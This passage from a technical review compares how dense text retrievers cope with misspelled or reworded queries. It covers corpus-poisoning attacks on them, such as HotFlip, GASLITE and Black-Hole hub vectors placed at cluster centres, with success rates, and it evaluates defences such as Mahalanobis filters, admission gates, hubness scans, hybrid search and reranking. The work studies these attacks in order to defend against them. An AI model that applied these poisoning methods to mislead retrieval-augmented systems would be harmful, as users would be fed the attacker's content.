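Li and colleagues made a broader comparison in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, evaluating the keyword method BM25, two older-style encoders (Contriever and BGE-M3) and six encoders built from language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the six, Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and gte-Qwen2 (GTE for short), are general-purpose. The other three, ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, specialise in queries that require reasoning.

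They left BM25 out of the robustness tests and changed queries for the other eight in five ways.

| Change | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Add, delete, replace or swap letters in one word | "who is the leader of the ontario pc paryt" |
| Reordering | Swap two words | "who back the doc in plays to the future" |
| Synonym | Replace one word | "when did the apple iphone se arriving out" |
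| Paraphrase | Translate the query into another language and back, or rewrite it with a language model | "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" |
| Keywords only | Delete words such as "the" and "where" | "donkey talk bible" |

On MS MARCO, misspelling one word lowered Contriever's nDCG@10 by about 42%. The drop was about 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, about 17% for BGE-M3, and 6% to 12% for the three general-purpose models. Synonyms affected the models much more evenly, lowering each score by 22% to 27%. Paraphrases lowered scores by 13% to 20%, and reducing queries to keywords lowered them by 3% to 10%.

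Models that were robust to one change were not always robust to another. Contriever lost the most from misspellings but lost only about 3% on Natural Questions when two words were swapped, less than several of the newer models. BGE-M3 lost about 20% on the same dataset when queries were reduced to keywords, more than any other model.

Query length probably matters too. MS MARCO queries average six words, so changing one word can remove much of the meaning. HotpotQA queries average almost 18, and paraphrasing them reduced performance by only about 3%. A drop in performance also doesn't always mean that the encoder is fragile. "Arriving out" is a poor substitute for "come out", so an encoder that moves the query's vector after that change may be representing the new wording correctly.

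### Poisoning the same retrievers

Li and colleagues also poisoned three collections using an optimised version of HotFlip, from the same family of methods as the older attack on E5. With full access to each encoder, they generated 50-token nonsense documents, each aimed at a cluster of training queries. The table gives the share of new queries for which at least one of 50 inserted documents reached the top 20.

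| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Documents written for one retriever almost never worked against another. In every pairing, fewer than 1% of queries retrieved one.

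GTE's zeros show that this attack failed, but a stronger one might succeed. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test this version of GTE, but their GASLITE attack put its passage in the top ten for every known query with three other recent encoders, including one built, like this GTE model, from a Qwen2 model.

### Mean cosine and IsoScore as predictors

Li and colleagues tested whether geometry predicts robustness. They measured each model's mean cosine and IsoScore on the documents of each collection, then correlated both measures with the losses from the five query changes and with the success of the poisoning attack. They excluded Contriever because attackers can exploit its dot-product scoring by lengthening vectors, which left seven retrievers.

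The table gives the correlations with mean cosine that they highlight. A positive number means that more concentrated embeddings were associated with larger losses or more successful attacks.

| Disturbance | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synonym | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Reordering | – | 0.92 | – |
| Paraphrase | – | – | 0.79 |
| Poisoning | – | 0.91 | – |

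All of these are statistically significant at the 5% level except the 0.75 and 0.71 for HotpotQA, which fall just short. The link with misspellings and synonyms is the most consistent, since it appears in all three collections. They report a significant link with poisoning only on MS MARCO.

IsoScore was not consistently related to robustness. Its correlations with the losses from query changes were weak and varied in sign. Its correlations with poisoning were 0.65 on Natural Questions, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO, but none was significant.

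IsoScore ignores the common component, so it tests the claim about low-variance directions more closely than the other measure does, though still only indirectly. Higher IsoScores correlate with more successful attacks, which is the opposite of what should happen if uneven variance made retrieval easier to attack. The hub calculation predicts this correlation, since a central vector has a larger lead when the variance is spread over more directions.

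One model, BGE-M3, could also account for much of the pattern. IsoScore tends to be higher for embeddings with fewer coordinates, and BGE-M3 has 1,024, while the other six models have between 2,560 and 4,096. BGE-M3 was also the most frequently poisoned of the seven on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two collections with the higher correlations.

### How much seven retrievers can show

These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only seven models. The correlation of 0.92 between mean cosine and misspelling losses has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.99. The correlation of 0.65 between IsoScore and poisoning has an interval of −0.20 to 0.94, so the data are consistent with either a strong link or none.

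Two measures, six disturbances and three collections gave 36 correlations. If none of the links were real, about two would pass the 5% test by chance. Seven passed, all for mean cosine. That is more than chance would normally produce, but the seven are not independent, because they all involve the same retrievers. A strict correction for 36 tests would require a correlation of about 0.94, and only the 0.97 for synonyms on MS MARCO exceeds that.

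The correlation for poisoning on MS MARCO comes largely from a difference between two groups of models. The attack worked for 6% to 10% of queries with BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, and for less than 1% with the other four. Misspellings on MS MARCO also reduced performance more for these three than for the general-purpose models. Any property that separates these three from the rest would correlate with both results, even if it had nothing to do with geometry.

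The split does not hold on HotpotQA, where Linq went from one of the least affected models to the second most affected. Across the seven retrievers, success rates on the two collections correlate at only about 0.33, so no fixed property of a retriever could closely track both. Mean cosine changes somewhat with the documents, but probably not enough to explain why Linq's rate rose from 0.7% to 43.8%.

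Li and colleagues measured the geometry of the documents, although typos move queries and the attack also targets queries. They argue that this is reasonable because queries and documents share one embedding space and document collections give larger samples. But the two can be spread quite differently within that space, as they are in SFR-Embedding-2.

### Lowering the mean cosine on purpose

If concentrated embeddings cause fragility, making them less concentrated should make retrieval more robust. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on MS MARCO, with a penalty on high average cosines between documents. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the mean cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139, while nDCG@10, a measure of retrieval quality, stayed at 35.5. The model did not become consistently more robust to the five query changes.

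The flipping condition suggests why. If only the common component had shrunk, the shortest query shift that reverses the ranking of two documents would have become about 2.1 times as long, but a typo would probably have shifted the query farther by the same factor.

This is the best evidence that a high mean cosine does not by itself make search sensitive to typos. But it comes from one small model and one training procedure, and the penalty was applied to the documents, so the queries may have stayed more concentrated.

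Li and colleagues did not repeat the poisoning attack on the retrained model, although a lower mean cosine is more likely to help against that attack. In the hub calculation, a central vector's lead is proportional to $\sqrt c/(1+\sqrt c)$, where $c$ is the mean cosine. Reducing $c$ from 0.801 to 0.139 lowers this factor from 0.47 to 0.27, so the central vector would lose about 40% of its lead if the participation ratio stayed the same and queries spread out as much as documents. Li and colleagues also did not report whether the variance became more even, so their experiment does not test the claim about low-variance directions.

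Zhou and Bach, in *Spread-Out Regularization in Matryoshka Text Embeddings*, used a penalty that acts on both kinds of anisotropy. During training, it penalises the average squared cosine between different queries and between different relevant passages. For unit-length embeddings drawn independently from a cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, that average is

$$\lVert\mu\rVert^4+2\,\mu^{\top}\Sigma\,\mu+\sum_i\lambda_i^2.$$

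Shrinking the common component lowers the first term, and spreading the same total variance more evenly lowers the last term.

They trained ModernBERT, a model with 149 million parameters, with and without the penalty. The penalty raised the average retrieval score on ten tasks from 31.4 to 34.0 with ordinary training, and from 31.6 to 33.8 with Matryoshka training. In the Matryoshka version, the average absolute cosine between queries fell only from 0.301 to 0.280, and the figure for passages hardly changed. Retrieval improved despite this small drop, but it did not change in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the cosine fell far more.

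The improvement also depended on query length. The score rose from 31.0 to 33.3 for queries under 100 tokens, but fell from 66.8 to 65.5 for medium-length queries and from 63.5 to 62.3 for long ones. The overall advantage shrank from 4.4 points after the first pass through the training data to 2.3 after the third, so some of it may just reflect faster learning. Zhou and Bach did not test typos or attacks, and better results on ordinary queries do not show that a model is more robust.

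### When concentration comes from mixed meanings

A high mean cosine can have several causes, and some may be more harmful than others. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured mean cosines between sentences in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* and found values of about 0.2 for MPNet, 0.4 for BGE-large and 0.8 for E5-large, although the three encoders perform about equally well. They argue that concentration of embeddings harms retrieval mainly when it results from blending different meanings into one vector.

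Their mathematical argument treats the embedding of a text as the average of its sentence embeddings. Suppose there are $k$ unit-length sentence embeddings, and the average cosine distance between them (1 minus the cosine) is $C$. The average cosine distance between the text's embedding and its own sentences is then

$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C}.$$

For ten closely related sentences with $C=0.2$, this distance is 0.09. For ten unrelated sentences with $C=0.6$, it is 0.32, so the text's embedding is not close to most of its sentences. Real encoders process the whole text at once instead of averaging separate sentences, but the relationship still roughly held in a test with BGE-large, where the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88.

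Gao and colleagues then lengthened individual sentences by repeating them, adding the sentences that followed them, or adding random sentences from the same collection. All three methods made the embeddings more concentrated. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 of the original sentences as queries to search the longer texts, and checked whether each query still had the same nearest neighbours.

Repeating a sentence almost never changed its closest match, even when the sentence appeared ten times. Adding following or random sentences left the match unchanged only about 70% of the time for two-sentence texts, and less often for longer ones.

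This supports their argument but doesn't isolate the effect of mixed meanings, because the three sets of texts were not equally concentrated. For scientific abstracts, adding random sentences raised the mean cosine about three times as much as repetition did. The scoring method may also exaggerate the harm. When each text contains a sentence and the one after it, the second sentence of the collection appears in both the first and second texts. A search for that sentence that returns the first text apparently counts as a failure, even though the text contains it.

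The distinction still makes sense geometrically. A component that all documents share cancels out of the ranking, but mixing subjects within each document reduces the differences the ranking depends on. Both raise the mean cosine, so we can't tell from the mean alone which has happened.

### Training, scoring and size

The scoring formula explains some, but not all, of the largest differences between retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked four encoders that rank by dot product. Against two versions of Contriever, GASLITE got a single passage aimed at one subject into the top ten for more than 99% of unseen queries. The rates were 29% against ANCE and 25% against a second version of MPNet, both well within the range of the cosine encoders.

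The results for ANCE also fit poorly with a simple link between concentration and vulnerability. A message unrelated to the query scored 698 on average, and a passage optimised for that query scored 719, only 3% more. ANCE normalises its output, which probably keeps its vectors at similar lengths, so nearly all of them must point in almost the same direction. Yet attacks on one subject succeeded for fewer queries with ANCE than with E5 (29% against 43% with one passage, and 61% against 70% with ten). Only the 100 passages aimed at any subject did slightly better with ANCE, at 13% against 10%. The hub calculation is consistent with this mixed result, because the factor that depends on mean cosine can't exceed 0.5 and is already about 0.46 at a mean cosine of 0.7. Above that, the number of directions that share the remaining variance matters more.

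Training data can change how vulnerable a model is even when the scoring formula stays the same. The two versions of Contriever have the same architecture, but only one was trained on MS MARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted 100 passages aimed at MS MARCO queries on any subject. The attack reached the top ten for 94% of unseen queries with the version not trained on MS MARCO, and for 54% with the version trained on it. A simpler attack, which filled a passage with sample queries on one subject, worked for 16% of unseen queries with the first version and none with the second. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are more vulnerable on queries unlike those in their training data.

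Training could also explain the correlations with mean cosine, even if concentration does not itself affect robustness. A training set with few misspellings and little variety might both concentrate an encoder's embeddings and make it sensitive to typos. Li and colleagues can't check this for GTE, their most robust model, because its developers have not published its training details. GTE also lets each token use the words after it as well as those before it. When Li and colleagues changed the small Qwen3 model to do the same, its robustness did not consistently improve, though they note that the change may need much more training to take effect.

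Larger models were generally more robust within the Qwen3 family. From the 0.6-billion-parameter version to the 8-billion-parameter version, the loss from misspellings on Natural Questions fell from 17.4% to 10.1%, and the success rate of poisoning on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% to 11.0%. Li and colleagues do not report how mean cosine changed with size, so it is unclear whether geometry contributed. Size is a poor guide across families. MiniLM, with 23 million parameters, was much harder to poison than E5-base, with 109 million.

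Some encoders may move a query's vector farther than others do when its wording changes. As a rough measure, Li and colleagues averaged the spectral norms of each model's weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The correlations between this average and the losses from misspellings were between 0.21 and 0.47, and none was significant. The average leaves out much of what happens inside an encoder, including the steps that rescale vectors between layers. A more direct test would measure how far each misspelling moves a query's embedding and compare that distance with the shortest shift that would change the query's top results.

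## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Changing the geometry of the embeddings is an uncertain defence. Whitening can make retrieval more sensitive to shifts in low-variance directions, and training an encoder for a lower mean cosine did not make it consistently more robust to reworded queries. Most defences leave the embeddings unchanged and try to keep malicious documents out of the results.

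### Weighing each deviation by the spread

A malicious document can lie close to real documents and still be unusual if it deviates along a direction in which real documents barely vary. Mahalanobis distance gives such deviations heavy weight. Xian and colleagues used it to detect the documents from their own attack, each of which consists of a copied query followed by a malicious message.

The defender starts with an anchor set, a collection of clean documents that belong to the queries they want to protect. From the anchors' embeddings, the defender computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A new document with embedding $e$ then gets the score

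$$s(e)=(e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_\beta^{-1}(e-\mu),\qquad \Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)\,\Sigma+\beta\,\bar\lambda\,I,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Written out by principal direction, this is

$$s(e)=\sum_k\frac{(e_k-\mu_k)^2}{(1-\beta)\lambda_k+\beta\bar\lambda}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls shrinkage, which moves every eigenvalue partway towards the average. Without shrinkage, directions whose estimated variance is almost zero would dominate the score.

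Suppose documents have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.02 along two principal directions, as in the earlier examples. The table gives the scores of two documents that each differ from the mean along only one of these directions.

| Shrinkage $\beta$ | 0.3 from the mean, high-variance direction | 0.1 from the mean, low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

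The document in the last column is a third as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but without shrinkage it scores 25 times as high. If clean documents follow a normal distribution, the threshold that 5% of them exceed lies between 4 and 6 in every row. The filter therefore catches the low-variance deviation when $\beta$ is 0 or 0.01 but misses it at 0.2.

Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, and the score sums a contribution from each, so a single unusual coordinate is easier to miss. With 768 directions and no shrinkage, clean documents would score 768 on average, with a standard deviation of about 39. An otherwise typical document would have to deviate by about eight standard deviations along one direction to exceed the 5% threshold, which is a distance of 0.16 along the low-variance direction in the example.

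### How well Mahalanobis detection works

Xian and colleagues flagged every document whose Mahalanobis score was above the 95th percentile of the anchor set. This filter caught over 98% of the poisoned documents with MedCPT and Specter, encoders for medical and scientific text. A simpler filter based on vector length caught fewer than half. With Contriever, both filters caught over 95%, probably because Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors. The Mahalanobis filter also caught over 95% of the documents from PoisonedRAG, an attack that other researchers developed.

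It is unclear how much of this success comes from low-variance directions. When Xian and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.2, detection fell only from 99% to between 95% and 98%. At 0.2, every direction counts as having at least a fifth of the average variance, so the filter can't depend only on the lowest-variance directions. The poisoned documents also begin with a question, whereas the anchors are ordinary reference texts, so the filter may partly be detecting the general difference between queries and documents.

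The threshold flags 5% of the clean anchors by definition. If other clean documents score like the anchors, scanning the study's roughly 126,000 medical textbook passages would flag about 6,300 legitimate ones. Ten poisoned passages would be hard to find among them. Clean and poisoned documents were well separated in the published plots, so a stricter threshold might catch nearly as many poisoned documents with fewer false alarms, but Xian and colleagues report detection rates only for this one.

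The defender also needs anchors known to be clean that cover the protected queries. A legitimate document on a new subject could look as unusual as a poisoned one.

Ordinary distance from the mean gave much worse results in a different test. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) scored documents by their cosine distance from the collection's mean. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. The best F1 was 0.18 on Wikipedia articles and 0.01 on questions about computer security. Thornton used different attacks from Xian and colleagues, so their results are not directly comparable.

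*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns against relying on embeddings alone to detect poisoned documents. Both poisoned and relevant documents lie close to the query, so a simple classifier may confuse them.

The Mahalanobis filter also misses vectors at the centre of the collection. A Black-Hole vector placed exactly at the anchors' mean has no deviation from it, so it scores zero and passes. If the database rescales the vector to length 1, the vector moves outwards along the mean direction and the filter may flag it, but only if documents vary little along that direction. A defender could catch such vectors by also flagging unusually low scores, since real documents hardly ever lie near the centre.

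### Checking documents before they enter the index

A hub gives itself away by appearing in the results of too many queries. *When Global Gating Is Enough*, published in June 2026, describes an admission gate that checks for this before a document becomes searchable:

1. The operator chooses a set of sentinel queries. The main test used 5,571, of which 500 were the centres of document clusters and the rest were real queries.
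2. For each sentinel $q_j$, the system stores $\tau_j$, the score of the document currently in tenth place.
3. When a new document $d$ arrives, the system computes its score for every sentinel. If the score exceeds $\tau_j$, the document would displace another from that sentinel's top ten.
4. The system calculates the share of the $M$ sentinels for which this happens:

$$h(d)=\frac{\text{number of sentinels with } q_j\cdot d>\tau_j}{M}.$$

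5. If $h(d)$ exceeds a threshold, the document goes into quarantine for review. Otherwise the system adds it to the index and updates the stored scores.

The threshold was 0.0007, or about four of the 5,571 sentinels, and was set so that about 1% of 5,000 harmless documents would exceed it. The collection had 100,000 documents, so the average document held only 0.56 top-ten places.

The table shows the results with the encoder BGE-large. A universal hub targets all kinds of queries, and a concept hub targets one topic.

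| Type of document | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Universal hubs, inserted as vectors | 100% |
| Concept hubs, inserted as vectors | 100% in the main test |
| Concept hubs, written as text | 91% on average, 79–100% in five runs |
| Natural hubs | 86% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |

Natural hubs, the 1% of legitimate documents that appear in the most top-ten lists, probably account for most of the 1.2% of random documents that the gate flags. The false alarms therefore fall mainly on the documents that users retrieve most often, so they do more harm than one would expect from the low overall rate. On a second collection of general web and encyclopaedia texts, the gate flagged 94% of natural hubs. Counting displaced sentinels can't distinguish a popular document from a malicious one, so someone has to check a flagged document's source or content.

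An attacker can try to make a concept hub less visible outside its topic, but this also reduces its reach within the topic, as the table shows.

| Queries on the target topic that retrieve the hub | Sentinels that retrieve it | Hubs the gate caught |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21% | 100% |
| 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 93% |
| 7% | less than 0.1% | 36% |

The common component may explain this. With BGE-large, the average query on a topic has a cosine of 0.86 with the average query overall, so moving a document towards one topic's queries usually moves it towards the others too. This may also be why separate thresholds for each topic did not reliably help. They reduced the average share of text hubs caught from 91% to 85%.

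The gate caught only 58% of concept hubs with E5-large, the most anisotropic of five encoders by this cosine (0.96). Anisotropy alone does not explain the drop, because the gate caught every concept hub with GTE-large, which has a cosine of 0.95.

The gate adds little computation. Scoring a document and updating the stored values took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add it, or about 3%. Scoring time stayed roughly constant as the index grew to a million vectors. Using a faster approximate index changed 1.2% of the gate's decisions, but none of those changes let an attack through.

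The gate is designed to detect only hubs. A document aimed at a single query displaces few sentinels, so it passes. An attacker could also spread a hub's effect over many documents, each below the threshold. The gate is also weak where an isolated subject has few sentinels. In a collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 queries, an effective concept hub could escape detection.

### Scanning an existing index

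Cisco's *Adversarial Hubness Detector* checks for the same sign in documents that are already searchable. It runs up to 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each document appears in the top 20, giving more weight to high positions. It then measures how far each count lies above the median, a baseline that a few extreme hubs don't distort.

Further checks measure whether a document appears for queries on many unrelated subjects and whether it stays in the results when the queries shift slightly. Operators review the documents with the highest combined scores. Chang, Habler and Narajala, who helped develop the tool, recommend scanning these documents for malicious content.

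In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs. The top 20 included all ten hubs and ten false positives. In a collection of financial texts, the five highest-scoring documents were the five planted hubs.

Because the scan has a limited number of places for review, it can miss a targeted attack. When the developers planted ten hubs aimed at single subjects alongside 15 harmless universal hubs, the harmless ones filled all ten places. When the scan used only queries on the target subject, it found every malicious hub. Separate topic thresholds added nothing to the admission gate, which is consistent with this result because the gate flags every document above its threshold, so conspicuous hubs can't displace less conspicuous ones.

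The developers also scanned a million clean passages from MS MARCO to estimate the false alarm rate. Only one passage in a thousand scored above about 5, and none reached 10, whereas planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17. But those hubs were all planted in smaller test collections, so the test doesn't show how well the detector finds hubs in an index of a million passages. Reviewing the highest-scoring 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 documents per million.

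Detection also gets harder as the number of malicious documents grows, because they change what looks normal. The table gives the probability that a random malicious document scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Malicious share of the collection | Average over five collections | Worst collection |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.76 |
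| 30% | 0.82 | 0.62 |

On the admission gate's test data, the scan and the gate both caught every hub inserted as a vector. The gate stops a hub from entering, whereas a scan leaves it free to mislead users until the next run. But the scan can also find documents that entered before the gate existed or that target queries missing from the sentinel set.

### Tests against the Black-Hole attack

In their Black-Hole study, Li and colleagues tested three methods that reduce hubness by transforming the embeddings, all borrowed from research on classifying images from a few examples. ZN is a form of z-score normalisation. CL2 subtracts the mean and rescales every vector to length 1. noHub computes new embeddings on the surface of a sphere. The table shows the share of top-ten results that were malicious with Contriever, and the recall that remained.

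| Method | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | Recall, all three collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 55% | 53% | – |
| ZN | 83% | 65% | 69% | 86–90% |
| CL2 | 2% | 12% | 10% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1% | 14% | 47% | 5–11% |

ZN made the attack more successful, and noHub ruined the search results. CL2 stopped most of the attack but lost between a quarter and two fifths of recall. Li and colleagues use exact search as the standard, so recall here probably means the share of the original nearest neighbours still returned, relevant or not. If so, the harm to users may be smaller than it looks, as it was when only 128 directions of the MiniLM embeddings were kept.

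Li and colleagues also tried removing suspicious vectors while leaving the rest unchanged. Their filter uses a small sample of stored documents as probe queries and counts how often each vector appears among the probes' nearest neighbours. It removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median for vectors that appear at least once. The table gives the percentage of top-ten results that were malicious before and after filtering, for malicious vectors placed at the centres of document clusters and of public-query clusters.

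| Collection | Document centres, before | Document centres, after | Query centres, before | Query centres, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 7% | 93% | 92% |
| MS MARCO | 55% | 1.5% | 39% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 53% | 1.6% | 81% | 68% |

The filter preserved about 95% of recall and took only seconds with an approximate index. It largely failed against vectors aimed at queries because its probes were documents, which rarely retrieve a vector placed among queries.

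An existing filter, SeCon-RAG, had the same weakness. It flags vectors too close to the centre of a document cluster. On HotpotQA, it caught 98.3% of the vectors at document centres but only 13.5% of those at query centres.

These results suggest that defenders should use real queries as probes. The admission gate uses them for most of its sentinels. Cisco's detector can include them too, although its main tests sampled stored items and cluster centres. Nobody seems to have tested either defence against vectors aimed at query centres.

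Another filter, TrustRAG, divides each query's top ten results into two groups and flags the more tightly packed one. It caught 74% of malicious vectors placed at document centres and 58% of those placed at query centres. But malicious vectors had already displaced most legitimate documents from the top ten, so only one to three clean results remained after filtering.

Re-embedding the whole collection with a new model replaces every malicious vector with one that matches the attached text, but Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often.

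A spot check would take much less work when an operator downloads ready-made embeddings. The operator could re-encode a random sample of the texts with the original model and compare the results with the supplied vectors. If 1% of the vectors were malicious, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test this check, and it would not help against attackers who write text for the encoder to embed.

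### Controlling who can add documents

Corpus poisoning requires an attacker to insert documents into the collection, so restricting who can add them addresses the cause. This defence suits a system built on a company's internal manuals better than one built on Wikipedia or on research papers from many sources.

None of these studies measured how much such restrictions reduce successful attacks. *When Global Gating Is Enough* did evaluate a rule that rejects every document from an untrusted source. The rule stops all hubs from untrusted sources, but it keeps false alarms at 1% only if the operator already trusts the sources of 99% of legitimate documents. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can invent plausible sources for their texts, so a source check has to verify where a document came from rather than accept the source named in its text.

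Source checks could complement the admission gate. An operator who reviewed only the flagged documents could quickly approve a natural hub from a known author. The paper proposes this combination but does not test it.

### Adding keyword search

Hybrid search combines embedding similarity with a keyword score such as BM25, so a document that scores highly only because of its position in the embedding space loses much of its advantage.

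Thornton tested this on 67,941 security questions and answers, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Each attack inserted two documents that had to appear together in the top five. The score for a query $q$ and document $d$ was

$$\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d),$$

where $\hat v$ is the embedding score and $\hat b$ the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. With embeddings alone, both documents appeared in 19 of 50 attacks, or 38%. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, they never appeared together. With only 50 attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

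Hybrid search did much less against attacks that also targeted the keyword score. Thornton reports that these succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, but this range is not comparable with the 38% because it counts only attacks whose documents also stayed out of most results for harmless queries. By that standard, the original attacks on embedding search succeeded only 6% of the time. Both documents reached the top five in every adapted attack. However, Thornton ran these attacks on a sample of only 2,000 documents, which gave the malicious ones less competition.

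On 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the original attacks placed both documents in the top five every time, even when hybrid search added keyword matching. Thornton counts the attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for nearly all harmless queries, which made them easy to notice.

Hybrid search should also be weak against documents that copy the user's query, since they contain all the keywords in it. Its effect on the quality of ordinary results is uncertain, because Thornton did not measure it.

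### Reranking

A reranker is a second model that processes the query together with each retrieved document and reorders the results. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so it usually scores only the top results from the embedding search. Its scores don't depend on the distances between stored vectors.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three existing attacks on question-answering systems with six language models. Without chunking or reranking, the attacks produced the attacker's chosen answer for 84% to 96% of questions. With both, they succeeded for 12% to 37%. When there was no attack, adding both changed accuracy by −3.5 to +5.3 points, with no consistent direction, so the defence did not clearly make ordinary answers worse. The improvement can't be attributed to reranking alone, because chunking was added at the same time and splitting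 up a malicious document can also weaken it.

Reranking is much less effective against other attacks. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack that rewords a text without changing its meaning. Malicious passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries without a defence, 73.2% with a small reranker and about 68% with stronger ones. Combining hybrid search with the small reranker reduced the rate to 67.3%. Reranking added 100 to 200 milliseconds per query.

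The Black-Hole attack's success rate stayed above 80% even when the reranker received more candidates. A reranker can only choose from the documents the embedding search gives it, and malicious vectors may fill most of that list.

Attackers who know a system's defences can adapt to them. Nie and colleagues' own attack, designed for systems that use chunking and reranking, succeeded for more than 88% of questions. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) attacked their own filter and achieved success rates of up to 35%.

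### Flagging small score gaps

An operator could also flag queries whose top results have nearly equal scores, then retrieve more documents or warn the user. Flagging adds little computation because the search has already produced the scores, but no study seems to have tested whether it prevents errors or attacks.

The geometry suggests that flagging queries whose last returned document barely outscores the next one would help only with small disturbances such as rounding. The score gap between ranks 10 and 11 is usually tiny in a large collection, so a system that returns ten documents might flag almost every query. That gap also barely predicted how many neighbours changed when researchers deleted low-variance directions.

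A small gap in score between the top result and the next one is a poor sign of poisoning. GASLITE's passages for a known query probably scored well above the best real documents in E5-base. A successful attack can therefore produce an unusually large gap, and a system that flags only small gaps would treat the poisoned result as reliable.
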